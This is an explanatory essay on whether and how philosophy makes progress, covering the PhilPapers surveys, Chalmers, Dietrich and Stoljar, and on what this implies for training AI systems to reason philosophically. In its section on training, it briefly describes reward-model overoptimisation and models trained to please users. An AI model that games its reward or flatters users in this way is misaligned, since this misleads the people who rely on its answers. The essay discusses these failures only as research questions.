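# What the history of philosophical progress shows about building AI that reasons philosophically

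## What does the history of philosophy have to do with building AI?

Philosophers study very general questions, such as what makes an action right, whether people have free will, what knowledge is, and which beings are conscious. They work mainly by argument, because they can rarely settle these questions with an experiment or a proof. Many of the old disputes continue, but few people now defend vitalism, logical positivism or sense-datum theory, views that many philosophers or scientists once held. Vitalists thought that living things depend on a force or principle not found in non-living matter. Logical positivists thought that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by meaning or logic alone, or if observation can bear on its truth. Sense-datum theorists thought that in perception we are directly aware of mind-dependent objects, such as a red patch, rather than physical objects, such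 as a tomato.

People who build AI systems have some practical reason to care how that happened. They want those systems to act on ideas such as honesty and harm, but nobody has a finished account of what these ideas mean. A system or its makers could start with a mistaken account. Humans seem to have caught such mistakes at least a few times, and how they did it may bear on whether a machine could do the same.

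### What makes a question philosophical

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives a working definition of conceptual questions for a collection of graded arguments on which to test AI models. Under this definition, a question is conceptual if nobody has realistic access to a correct answer to check against and no method for settling it is widely accepted, but people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments.

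Most philosophical questions are conceptual, in that people don't agree on what would settle them. Whether a chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question, and neither is whether some fast procedure can factor any number into primes. Mathematicians may need decades to solve a problem like that, but they agree on what would settle it. Many subjects contain both kinds of question. In voting theory, whether a set of rules is consistent can be settled by proof, but which rules a good voting system should satisfy is a conceptual question.

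An example from Cooper and colleagues illustrates the second property. Nobody can look up whether utilitarianism (roughly, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most good overall) is the best moral theory, but we can still say something definite about the objections to it. One objection is that the theory breaks down when the amounts of good are infinite. Both sides can agree that this objection is hard to answer if the utilitarian has ignored infinite cases, and nearly irrelevant if the utilitarian was talking only about finite ones.

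This definition describes the state of an inquiry at a given time, so a question can stop being conceptual once someone finds a way to test the answers. The definition also depends on the assumption that argument produces progress, which some philosophers doubt.

### How a language model is made

A language model is an AI system that developers first train to predict text. At each point in an enormous body of writing, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After enough training, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including good and bad philosophy, since the training text contains plenty of both.

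More training follows, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers the main kinds. Developers show the model examples of questions with suitable answers, which mostly teaches it the format of a helpful reply. They also train it on preferences. A human rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices a separate program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, developers commonly link scores to choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

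probability that the rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Developers fit the scores so that these probabilities match the raters' choices, then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In some versions, another AI model does the rating. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several, including Constitutional AI, in which a written set of principles guides the ratings. The book also has a section on overoptimisation, a known weakness of the whole approach. If developers train a model too hard to maximise the reward model's scores, it produces answers that score well but that people don't like.

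The newest kind of training replaces raters with verifiable rewards, which are training signals based on answers that a program can check automatically. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes a set-up in which a fixed rule compares the model's output with a reference answer. This suits mathematics and programming, where accuracy generally depends on whether the final answer is correct, according to *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025). The model can make thousands of attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to the right answers. Cooper and colleagues contrast models' rapid progress on such tasks with the difficulty of improving them on conceptual questions.

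A checking program needs a reference answer, but no one has access to the correct answer to a conceptual question. A developer could enter their own answer ("people have free will: true"), but the model would then learn the developer's opinion. A program can check some philosophical work, such as whether a conclusion follows logically from its premises. But philosophers who agree that an argument is valid usually then dispute its premises, which the program can't check.

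The remaining option is ratings, which measure what raters like, and that may or may not be good reasoning. Cooper and colleagues point out that a more capable model can have worse judgement if its developers trained it harder to please users, and that safety training could make a model less willing to question widely accepted ideas, as philosophers often have to.

### Why an AI would need philosophy at all

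In January 2026 Joe Carlsmith argued in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that leaving philosophy to humans will not always be possible. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

One thing philosophers do is work out how a concept that people apply easily to ordinary cases applies to strange ones. Machine-learning researchers have a very similar problem, out-of-distribution generalisation, which is about how a system behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to encounter such inputs all the time. If they act on concepts like "honest" and "harmless", they will have to apply them to decisions that no human has faced, because no human has had so much information or so much ability to affect the outcome.

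Manipulation is the main example. Brainwashing someone is clearly manipulative, but it is less clear whether emotional rhetoric is. People have rough habits for dealing with this, which developed among speakers who could not predict one another very well. An AI that could foresee a listener's reaction to every possible phrasing would be in a new position. It might also be unable to ask a person for guidance, because the situation could be too complicated to explain or there might be no time. Asking could also raise the same problem, if the AI can tell that one phrasing of the question will get a yes and another a no.

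Carlsmith wants AIs that can do, and are disposed to do, "human-like philosophy", meaning philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith doesn't simply call it "correct" philosophy because he is not sure that the word always applies. For example, there may be no single right way to extend our present moral practices to the question of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and people may still care a great deal that the extension goes their way. If so, teaching an AI philosophy would be more like bringing it up in a culture than like teaching it physics.

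Carlsmith limits this concern to philosophical mistakes that are both hard to recognise and hard to undo. An AI does not need subtle philosophy to recognise that people do not want it to kill everyone or lie about its motives. Many philosophical mistakes do little damage, and in many cases an AI that was unsure could ask.

Other subjects that rely on judgement sometimes get feedback. A forecast about next year, for example, can be graded when the year is over. Carlsmith thinks this never happens in philosophy, and above all in ethics. We can observe how opinion changes and where people come to agree, but that doesn't show whether they are right.

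### Reflective equilibrium, and a doubt about it

Carlsmith's description of the right kind of reflection follows a method called reflective equilibrium. A person starts with judgements about particular cases, looks for general principles that explain them, and adjusts both until they fit together. Nelson Goodman set out a version of the method for logic in the 1950s, and John Rawls later named it and made it famous in ethics. Carl Knight, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

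The concept of knowledge is an example. A natural principle is that knowing something means having a true belief and a good reason for it. Suppose a woman glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Her belief about the time is true and she has a good reason for it, yet most philosophers would say that she does not know what time it is. Either the principle needs to be revised or the judgement about the clock is mistaken.

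The method can only work with the judgements put into it. Admitting only those a person holds with confidence would exclude weaker judgements that might have corrected the strong ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who still feels some pull towards equality and liberty.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, has a deeper objection. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, DiGiovanni suggested that it might be a mistake to build reflective equilibrium into the definition of what AIs are supposed to do. *How to not do decision theory backwards* (DiGiovanni, 2026) makes the full case. Imagine a friend who plays an unfamiliar dice game at a casino. The odds were too complicated to work out, but playing seemed intuitively right, so the friend concludes that winning is likely. This is obviously backwards.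 DiGiovanni thinks that philosophers do something similar when they treat a strong feeling about what to choose as support for a theory that recommends it. To judge that one should choose an option is just to claim that there are decisive reasons for it, so any support for the theory must come from those reasons. Intuitions about cases can help people find the reasons, but the reasons then have to be convincing by themselves.

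A defender of the method can reply that a strong intuition may reflect a good reason that nobody has yet put into words. DiGiovanni accepts this possibility but sees little evidence for it, because people get very poor feedback on whether their intuitions of this kind turn out well. A track record would support the reply, but DiGiovanni has not seen anyone offer one.

The objection seems strongest for questions about what to do. It is less clear that it applies to the stopped clock case, since "she doesn't know the time" is not a claim about reasons for choosing anything, and similar verdicts led many philosophers to give up the simple account of knowledge. Carlsmith's essay came out before DiGiovanni's and contains no direct reply to it, but its account of human-like philosophy leaves room for one. Carlsmith says only that philosophers "typically" work by reflective equilibrium, and the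 official definition refers to whatever humans would endorse on reflection. If reflection led people to drop the method, human-like philosophy would no longer use it. A developer who rewarded a model for reaching equilibrium could not answer the objection this way.

### The inference from history

Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to do human-like philosophy more or less by default, and worries more about whether they will use that ability. An AI that is better than humans at everything would have the ability by definition, but the claim needs some support for the systems that come before it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about the nature of philosophy, objected in a comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that an AI might look philosophically competent while missing important parts of what humans do.

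The history of philosophy offers some reason for hope. People held some false philosophical views and later gave them up, so something corrected these errors even though nobody had a complete theory of good philosophy. A model that learns from human writing and feedback might therefore pick up the same means of correction, much as it picks up grammar without anyone stating the rules.

This argument is attractive, but it could go wrong in several places. For one, the abandoned views may not have been errors. If nobody has the right answer to a conceptual question, it is hard to know that the old answer was wrong. We can sometimes tell without knowing the right answer, because a view can contradict itself or conflict with later observations. Otherwise, the historical record shows only that the view lost defenders.

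Even a mistaken view can disappear for bad reasons. If a field's old believers retire and its new recruits find the subject dull, support for the view will decline just as it would if a good argument had persuaded everyone. A model that learned from that field's writings would learn which side won but not how to tell a bad view from a good one, because good arguments didn't settle the question.

Or the reasons may have been good but out of a model's reach. If experiments overturned a view, then skill in argument was not enough, and a system that couldn't run experiments would have been stuck where the philosophers were. If overturning it took decades of argument between people with different training and loyalties, the ability may belong to the community rather than to any one member, and copying one very good philosopher would not reproduce it. Another problem is that most of a current model's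 training text was written after all three views had been abandoned, so it contains the verdict along with the arguments. Such a model's rejection of vitalism is therefore not evidence that it could have found the mistake itself.

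## How far have philosophers come to agree?

If philosophers correct their mistakes, we might expect them to agree more over time. Agreement does not prove they are right, but we can measure it.

### Measuring progress by agreement

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), David Chalmers asks whether philosophy has made any progress, whether it has made as much as science, and if not, why not. He thinks it has obviously made some, and spends most of the paper on the other two questions.

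He uses collective convergence to the truth as his measure for comparing philosophy with science. A field converges collectively when the share of its members who agree on an answer grows over time. He applies the measure only to the big questions, those that a field's members at a given time would name as its most important. For philosophers these include how the mind relates to the body, whether there is a god, whether we have free will, and how we know about the world outside our minds. Convergence counts as "large" if it matches what mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology achieved on their own big questions over the same period.

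The measure tracks growth in agreement because judging a field by its current level of agreement would be unfair. People call a question big partly because they disagree about it, so today's big questions will always look unsettled. A better test is how far opinion has converged on the big questions of an earlier time, such as 1809.

Chalmers argues that philosophy fails this test. His empirical premise is that philosophers have not largely converged on answers to the big questions. His bridging premise is that if they have not largely converged on any answers, they have not largely converged on the true ones.

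The bridging premise could be false, even though it sounds like a truism, because "large" means "as large as in the hard sciences". Suppose scientists had quickly agreed on falsehoods while philosophers slowly moved towards agreement on true answers. Philosophy would then show less convergence than science but more convergence to the truth. Chalmers thinks we can rule this out if agreement among scientists is at least as likely to be correct as agreement among philosophers.

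Someone might object that most scientific theories turn out to be false. He answers this objection by asking coarse questions with only a few possible answers. For example, many chemists in 1909 were badly wrong about the structure of atoms, but those who said that atoms exist were right.

That leaves the empirical premise, which is a claim about what philosophers believe, so it needs data.

### The PhilPapers Surveys

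In 2009 David Bourget and Chalmers sent a questionnaire to the members of 99 leading philosophy departments in North America, Europe and Australasia. About 47% of the roughly 2,000 people replied. Each of the thirty questions had two to four options, which people could "accept" or "lean toward". The published totals combine both answers. Everything else went under "other", including replies that the question was unclear, that there was no fact of the matter, or that some unlisted view was correct.

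The only view with more than 80% support was that there is an external world and that we can know about it (82% of respondents). Three more views had over 70%: atheism (73%), the view that we can know some things independently of experience (71%), and scientific realism (75%), which is roughly the view that our best scientific theories describe the world as it is. On 23 of the 30 questions, the most popular view had less than 60% support.

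Chalmers names eight of the thirty survey questions as examples of the big questions of the past. Only two of the eight, on the external world and on God, had a view with more than 60% support. He discounts the one on the external world because the harder question is how we know about that world, which the survey did not cover.

The share of the leading view is a crude measure when questions have different numbers of options. A slightly better one is the chance that two respondents picked at random gave the same answer. To find it, square the share of each answer and add the results. For the external world, where the other answers had 5%, 4% and 9%, this gives

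0.82² + 0.05² + 0.04² + 0.09² ≈ 0.68.

For the question about what we are aware of in perception, with four theories and a large "other" group, it gives

0.32² + 0.12² + 0.11² + 0.03² + 0.42² ≈ 0.31.

Even 0.31 is a high estimate, because more than half of it comes from counting the 42% who chose "other" as agreeing with one another. If no two of them agreed, the chance of agreement would fall to 0.13. The same change would hardly affect the figure for the external world.

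Chalmers suggests a more refined statistic, Krippendorff's alpha. It equals 1 − (Do/De), where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Full agreement scores 1 and chance-level agreement scores 0. He would also adjust it so that a view's rise from 79% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 40% to 60%. On a yes-or-no question, the chance that two randomly chosen respondents give the same answer already does this. It rises from 0.67 to 0.98 in the first case and stays at 0.52 in the second, because the majority and minority swap places.

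### What changed by 2020

The organisers ran the survey again in October and November 2020, asking a hundred questions, including the original thirty. They wrote to 7,685 philosophers in a wider range of departments and countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. To compare the two surveys fairly, they looked separately at 100 departments like those in the first, where 648 of 2,407 people (27%) took part.

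The table uses those comparable departments and covers the eight big questions. The matching chance again counts "other" as one answer.

| Question | Leading answer | Share in 2009 | Share in 2020 | Matching chance in 2009 | Matching chance in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External world | It exists and we can know about it | 81.6% | 83.2% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| God | Atheism | 72.8% | 74.2% | 0.57 | 0.58 |
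| Free will | Compatibilism (we can be free even if earlier causes determine what we do) | 59.1% | 62.8% | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Mind | Physicalism (the mind is physical) | 56.5% | 57.4% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Status of morality | Moral realism (there are moral facts) | 56.4% | 59.9% | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Nature of philosophy | Naturalism (roughly, philosophy is continuous with science) | 49.8% | 43.2% | 0.37 | 0.35 |
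| Source of knowledge | Empiricism (mainly experience) | 35.0% | 33.0% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Right action | Deontology (some acts are wrong even when they have the best results) | 25.9% | 22.5% | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The average matching chance over the eight questions rose from 0.43 to 0.45. Some of this small rise is spurious. For instance, no theory of right action gained support, and the figure for that question rose only because more people chose "other".

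Opinion moved further on some narrower questions. The organisers measured this by "swing", the change in how far an option is ahead of or behind the average option. One of the largest swings, 6.7 points, was towards non-classical logic, which covers systems that drop some standard logical law. But its share rose only from 15.4% to 17.0%, while classical logic fell from 51.6% to 39.8%, with most of that loss going to "other". Some of the apparent movement may come from the 2020 form, which made it easier to endorse several answers at once, because the comparison counts people who did so as "other".

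Among the philosophers who answered both surveys, most net swings were under two points. This fits the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds, though changes in opposite directions would cancel out in the net figures.

The largest swing in this group, 5.9 points, was on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. More people than before said not to divert it. But in 2020 the organisers had added a case in which the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge. Among people who refused to push, those who saw that case first were more likely to refuse to divert the trolley too, so the new question may have caused part of the swing.

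A field's overall opinion can also change as people join and leave, even if no one changes their mind. Belief in knowledge independent of experience rose from 71% to 75% in the comparable departments, but fell from 74% to 72% among the people who answered both times. Views that did better in departments than among these individuals were often those younger philosophers favoured.

### What the surveys cannot show

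Most respondents were in the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking universities; 1,430 of the 1,785 gave it as theirs in 2020. The organisers left out questions from non-Western and non-analytic traditions because they could not find any that suited multiple choice and were familiar to enough respondents. A survey of philosophers elsewhere might find a different pattern of agreement.

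The totals also don't show where specialists disagree with other philosophers. In 2020, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. The specialists may know the arguments better, or religious people may be more likely to enter the field. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, so the overall majority for atheism is weak evidence that the arguments favour it.

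The biggest gap in the evidence is that the two surveys were only eleven years apart, so we can learn very little from them about convergence over a century. Nobody ran a similar survey in 1909 or 1809. Chalmers says that a proper test would need surveys of philosophers at regular intervals in the past, and matching surveys of mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. He predicts that they would show much less convergence in philosophy than in those fields, but for now he has to rely on a rougher comparison.

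### Hilbert's problems and Russell's

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert listed 23 unsolved problems. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*, a short introduction to the subject. By Chalmers's count, mathematicians had clearly solved around ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven more. None of the problems in Russell's book had led to universal agreement, and almost none had come close.

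Mathematicians have since made progress on the eighth problem, which includes the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's Claude model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he published 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument, instead of a conventional paper.

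*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate checking programs had accepted every step.

This does not close the whole of the eighth problem, which also covers questions such as whether every even number above two is the sum of two primes. An updated count, as of late 2026, looks roughly like this:

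- Mathematicians agree that nine of the 23 problems are solved.
- They have settled important parts of two more, the sixth and the eighth.
- Five have substantial results, but mathematicians disagree about whether these answer what Hilbert asked.
- Five remain open.
- Two are too vague for anyone to say what would solve them.

The Riemann case shows how strongly a proof can compel agreement. Experts accepted the answer within a day, before anyone had explained the ideas behind it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) predicts that reaching a rigorous human understanding of the answer will be arduous. Philosophers, by contrast, often understand each other's arguments well and still disagree.

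Russell's topics included whether physical objects exist, whether we can know anything independently of experience, whether there are universals (general things such as whiteness, which many objects can share), and what truth is. The 2009 survey had questions on or close to all four. The majorities on the first two were 82% and 71%, as mentioned above. On truth, 51% favoured Russell's view that a belief is true if it corresponds to a fact. On abstract objects, which include universals on many accounts, 39% believed in them and 38% rejected them.

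The comparison is not entirely fair. Hilbert said he had mostly chosen definite, specific problems, while Russell was introducing beginners to very general ones. If Hilbert had filled his list with vague problems, mathematics would have a worse record. But Chalmers is comparing the questions that each field considers important, and his case is stronger if mathematicians' important questions tend to be ones they can settle.

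Another objection is that philosophy doesn't get credit for its successes because successful areas of it become separate fields. Physics was once part of philosophy, and psychology, logic, linguistics and economics separated from it later. Chalmers replies that we can measure progress from a date after physics had separated, and that the fields that left later resolved only a small fraction of the big philosophical questions of 1809 or 1909.

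Other questions may have disappeared from the list because philosophers settled them. He suggests two examples, whether all people are equal and whether certain versions of idealism (the view that reality is fundamentally mental) are viable. He accepts that such cases exist but thinks they are rarer than in the hard sciences. He may well be right, but the evidence is thin, because a modern survey covers questions that philosophers still find worth asking and so tends to miss the ones they have finished with.

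### Agreement about what is false

Chalmers took his thesis partly from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who wrote in 2004 that philosophers agree on almost nothing. Physicists argue at the edge of their subject but have a large body of settled theory behind them, whereas in philosophy, according to van Inwagen, the cutting edge "is pretty much the whole of it".

He allowed for one kind of exception. He thought that if most philosophers do accept some thesis, it will be a negative one, that a particular view is wrong. One of his examples was that formalism, roughly the view that mathematics is the manipulation of symbols according to rules, is not the right philosophy of mathematics. Another was that knowledge is not simply justified true belief, which the stopped clock example counts against.

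The 2020 survey gives some support to both. Only 6% of those who answered a question on the foundations of mathematics chose formalism. Agreement about knowledge is weaker than its reputation suggests, since 24% still chose justified true belief. About 63% either preferred a different analysis or thought no analysis was possible.

Chalmers also informally asked philosophers on the internet for arguments that nearly everyone in the field regards as successful. The great majority of their suggestions were arguments against fairly specific views.

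Negative agreement is probably easier to reach because accepting one theory of perception requires rejecting all its rivals, while a single good objection may be enough to reject one theory. The usual measures of agreement barely reflect negative agreement. If a field divides equally among four theories, two members chosen at random have a 0.25 chance of agreeing. If the supporters of one theory give it up and spread evenly over the other three, that chance rises only to 0.33. Yet the whole field now agrees that the abandoned theory is false, and if they are right, a quarter of them have corrected a mistake.

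For this reason, abandoned views are the best place to look for progress in philosophy. A historian can study why people gave up a theory without deciding which surviving theory is true. But to call a view abandoned, we need evidence that many people once held it, and low support in a survey is not enough. For example, only 2% of respondents in 2020 thought that some particles are conscious, but that figure doesn't show that the idea was ever popular.

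Clear cases are also fairly uncommon. Chalmers observes that when philosophers find a good objection to a major view, its defenders usually give up the weakest version and develop a more sophisticated one. The sense-datum theory did lose nearly all its support. Its support stood at 3% in 2009 and 2% in 2020, but most of the decline happened before anyone measured it, so the reasons have to be found in what philosophers wrote at the time.

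## Can philosophy make progress without agreement?

By Chalmers's measure, a field makes almost no progress if everyone gives up one bad theory and then splits over three others. Some philosophers think this should count for more, while others think philosophy has made no progress at all.

### Aristotle on a modern campus

In *There Is No Progress in Philosophy* (2011), Eric Dietrich argues that philosophy is the same now as it was three thousand years ago, apart from some modern language and logic. He imagines Aristotle falling through a time warp onto a present-day campus. In a physics lecture, Aristotle learns that a feather and an iron ball fall at the same rate in a vacuum, and that an astronaut has confirmed this on the moon. In other classes, he hears that the Milky Way is not in the atmosphere and that living things do not arise by spontaneous generation. He keeps fainting at what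 he hears. But he easily follows a metaphysics class on essences and an ethics class on virtue, and raises his hand in both to point out errors.

The reading habits of physicists and philosophers fit this account. Physicists regard Einstein's theory as true and can teach it with better mathematics, so they don't study his 1905 papers. Philosophers still read Frege and Wittgenstein closely because the exact words matter for theories they regard as interesting rather than true.

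Dietrich thinks philosophy differs from science because its victories don't last, not because philosophers are unusually stubborn. Scientists rarely convert their opponents either, but a better scientific theory wins over the next generation. In philosophy, for example, many people once thought that "water is H₂O" was true but could have been false, since people had to investigate the world to discover it. In 1970 Saul Kripke argued that "water" and "H₂O" refer to the same stuff in every possible situation, so if water is H₂O, it could not have been anything else. His argument was hugely influential, but by 1975 Allan Gibbard was defending identities that could have been false, and both views still have supporters. If this is typical, an abandoned view may only be temporarily out of favour.

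The Aristotle story is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on which classes he attends. Dietrich admits that Aristotle could not have imagined modern logics, so a logic class might have made him faint too. He would also have trouble finding an ethics professor who shared his belief that some people are slaves by nature.

Dietrich says that activists and politicians changed people's minds about slavery, that philosophers mostly followed, and that philosophers still can't agree on why slavery is wrong. He may be right about who deserves the credit, but nearly everyone gave up a false view about slavery without agreeing on the theory that explains why it was false.

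### Old problems and their successors

Daniel Stoljar defends what he calls "reasonable optimism" about philosophical progress. In *Philosophy*, an article for Oxford University Press, he distinguishes the topics of philosophy from the questions people ask about them. Topics such as the relation between mind and body last for millennia, but the questions change with people's assumptions. Philosophers can answer a question and then overlook their success because a new one on the same topic has replaced it.

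One of his examples is a problem about meaning that W. V. O. Quine raised in 1960. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, in *Thinking about Progress*, set out Stoljar's version as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. There are facts about what words mean.
2. If there are such facts, facts about behaviour settle all of them.
3. If there are such facts, facts about behaviour do not settle all of them.

Quine supported the third claim with an imaginary linguist who hears a stranger say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "attached part of a rabbit". Quine argued that a translator could make either meaning fit everything the speakers do by suitably adjusting the rest of the translation.

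Solving the problem means finding out which claim to reject. According to Stoljar, philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists now agree on rejecting the second, because they have given up Quine's behaviourism. Philosophers still ask how meaning fits into the natural world, but no longer start by assuming behaviourism.

The example supports part of Stoljar's case, since the old question did depend on a premise that most current ones lack. But he cites no survey to show the consensus, and it is unclear who produced it. Coliva and Doulas, in *Philosophical Progress, Skepticism, and Disagreement*, raise a similar doubt about his claim that philosophers have solved Descartes's version of the mind–body problem. They have solved it only if they have rejected Descartes's view that matter is whatever takes up space. If this view is a philosophical assumption, it isn't clear that all philosophers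 have rejected it, and if scientists refuted it, philosophers can't take credit for it. Cognitive scientists also did much of the work against behaviourism. Slezak (2018), in *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, is more hostile, arguing that some controversies about the mind have hardly changed since the seventeenth century.

Stoljar's approach could also make problems too easy to solve. If a question includes the assumptions behind it, philosophers might "solve" it just by losing interest in one of them. Stoljar can avoid this by requiring knowledge for a solution. As Dellsén and colleagues read him, solving a problem roughly means coming to know its solution. But then a historian has to show both that people dropped the assumption and that they had good reasons to.

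### Four accounts of progress

Dietrich judges philosophical progress by whether there are true theories that most philosophers accept, while Stoljar judges it by whether problems have been solved, so they could agree on every historical fact and still disagree about whether philosophy has made progress. Dellsén and colleagues try to clarify what counts as progress by borrowing four accounts of it from philosophers of science.

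On the first account, a field progresses when its theories become more truthlike, meaning they capture more of the whole truth. Truthlikeness depends on both accuracy and informativeness. "The Earth is a sphere" is slightly false, but it is more truthlike than "the Earth is not flat", which is true but far less informative. Similarly, "knowledge is justified true belief" may be an improvement on "knowledge is true belief" even if it is false.

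On the second view, a field progresses when its unsolved problems become fewer or less important. The people working in a tradition decide what counts as a problem or a solution, and they can also make progress by deciding that a problem never mattered.

The third requires growth in knowledge, so a lucky guess is not enough. The fourth requires better understanding, which is roughly the ability to explain or predict things correctly. Understanding a car crash, for instance, involves seeing that the bald tyre and icy road contributed to it and that the car's colour did not.

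### When disagreement gets in the way

With these accounts in hand, Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, in *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?*, examine two routes from disagreement to a lack of progress.

One argument appeals to knowledge. If equally capable and well-informed experts disagree, each has a reason to doubt their own answer. If the doubt is serious enough, none of them knows the answer, and so the field has made no progress on it. The authors find the first part plausible but reject the step from "no knowledge" to "no progress". They imagine a field with a terrible record in which someone finally gets the right answer. The record gives everyone a reason to doubt that answer, so perhaps nobody knows it, yet success after repeated failure seems a clear example of progress. On this view, evidence and argument would promote progress by making the right answer easier to find, but they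 would not be part of what progress is.

Only the third account says that progress requires knowledge, and anyone who accepts that requirement will reject this example. But their objection assumes that a person can't know something their peers deny. Some philosophers think a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and on that view a person might know something despite their peers' disagreement.

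The other argument is that a field whose members disagree has no collective answer, and so seems to have achieved nothing. Dellsén and colleagues reply that progress comes in degrees. Suppose a field has a collective answer only when 80% of its experts accept it. It would be odd to count a rise in support for the truth from 75% to 85% as progress but not a rise from 65% to 75%. This reply is less effective against Chalmers's measure, which is based on growth in agreement, so both rises could count as progress.

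A different example is a stronger objection. Everyone in a field accepts theory A, and then half of them move to theory B, which is closer to the truth. If A captures 0.4 of the truth and B captures 0.6, to use invented scores, the average rises from 0.4 to 0.5, while the chance that two randomly chosen members agree falls from 1 to 0.5. On the truthlikeness account, the field has made progress even though its members agree less.

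Nobody can directly check how much progress philosophy has made. Dellsén and colleagues accept this and conclude that disagreement often hides progress rather than preventing it. But a historian can learn little from hidden progress about how philosophers correct their errors.

The accounts also allow a more careful pessimism than Dietrich's, on which philosophers make progress on some topics but losses on others cancel it out. Dellsén and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and a list of successes alone could not refute it. Another reply to pessimism is to deny that philosophy mainly aims at true answers to the big questions. Keren (2023), in *Disagreement, progress, and the goal of philosophy*, points out that the usual argument from disagreement assumes that it does.

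### Would an ideal community agree?

Most people in this debate assume that philosophers doing their work as well as possible would largely agree on the core questions. Grace Helton calls this the pro-convergence thesis in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect* (2022) and argues that it has a surprising and unwelcome consequence.

Helton describes two communities of philosophers, both as large and long-lived as you like. In one, almost everyone agrees about what we can know and how we should live, and they argue only about the details. In the other, they never settle anything for long. Some argue that they don't exist, and each generation overturns the assumptions of the last. Helton thinks something has obviously gone wrong in the first community, while the second might be flourishing.

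Her reaction doesn't change when she stipulates that the first community's members think freely, so it doesn't seem to come from a suspicion that someone is forcing them to agree. She also doubts that we just prefer what we are used to, since philosophers often complain about how much they disagree.

She offers a second argument for readers who don't share her reaction. It is very hard to imagine how a huge community could reach lasting agreement on the core questions for good reasons, even with much better versions of our present methods. More sophistication has sometimes produced more disagreement. When philosophers thought harder about what a theory of truth should do, some concluded that several theories are correct, which added another position to the dispute.

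Helton concludes that either wide agreement is a sign that a philosophical community is defective, at least in some areas, or our methods are so crude that no use of them could ever produce philosophical knowledge. She calls the second option philosophical primitivism.

Her argument relies heavily on what we can imagine, which is a poor guide to what a method can do. In 1835 Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. About 25 years later, scientists were working it out by passing starlight through prisms, which were already familiar in his day. Perhaps our present methods could also produce agreement in a way we can't yet imagine. Still, she gives a good reason not to treat agreement as valuable in itself.

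### Why philosophers converge so little

The best-known excuse for the lack of agreement is that questions move to new sciences once philosophers answer them. Russell wrote in *The Problems of Philosophy* that once definite knowledge about a subject becomes possible, people stop calling it philosophy. If every solved question leaves philosophy, those that remain will always look unsettled, however many philosophers solve. This helps explain low agreement in a survey taken today, but it explains less about the questions of an earlier century, because Chalmers can follow those into other fields.

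A second explanation is that philosophical arguments don't compel people to agree. Anyone who dislikes the conclusion of a valid argument can reject one of its premises. Coliva and Doulas note that a philosopher loses very little by doing this. If someone argues against scepticism from the premise "I know that there are tables", the sceptic can just deny that premise. A chemist who denied a result that many laboratories had repeated would have a harder time. Inconsistency is the one charge that philosophers can't easily dismiss, so we might expect an objection to be most effective when it exposes a conflict within a view. But this can't be the whole explanation, because we would still need to know why philosophers have found so few premises that are hard to deny.

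Colin McGinn thinks philosophical problems have solutions that the human mind is not equipped to find. As Dietrich summarises his theory, our minds work well when we can find simple elements and see how they combine into complex things, as in physics and chemistry. Philosophical problems do not have that form, so we are no better equipped to solve them than a chimpanzee is to unite relativity with quantum mechanics. This would explain why we lack the right answers, but not why we disagree, since creatures with the same limits could all make the same mistake. The theory is also hard to test, because it implies that we wouldn't understand a correct solution even if aliens gave us one. And it leaves open whether we can recognise some wrong answers, which may take less insight than finding the right one.

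The last explanation concerns how philosophers work together. In *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, a 2026 draft for the Aristotelian Society, Lewis Ross observes that philosophers now divide their labour much as scientists do. They break a question such as "what makes an action right?" into smaller ones about which consequences matter, what makes a life go well, and whether something can benefit a person who doesn't enjoy it. In principle they could combine the answers, but many think it is wrong to accept a philosophical claim just because an expert says so. If nobody relies on anyone else's results, thousands of papers on small questions may never add up to an answer to the big one.

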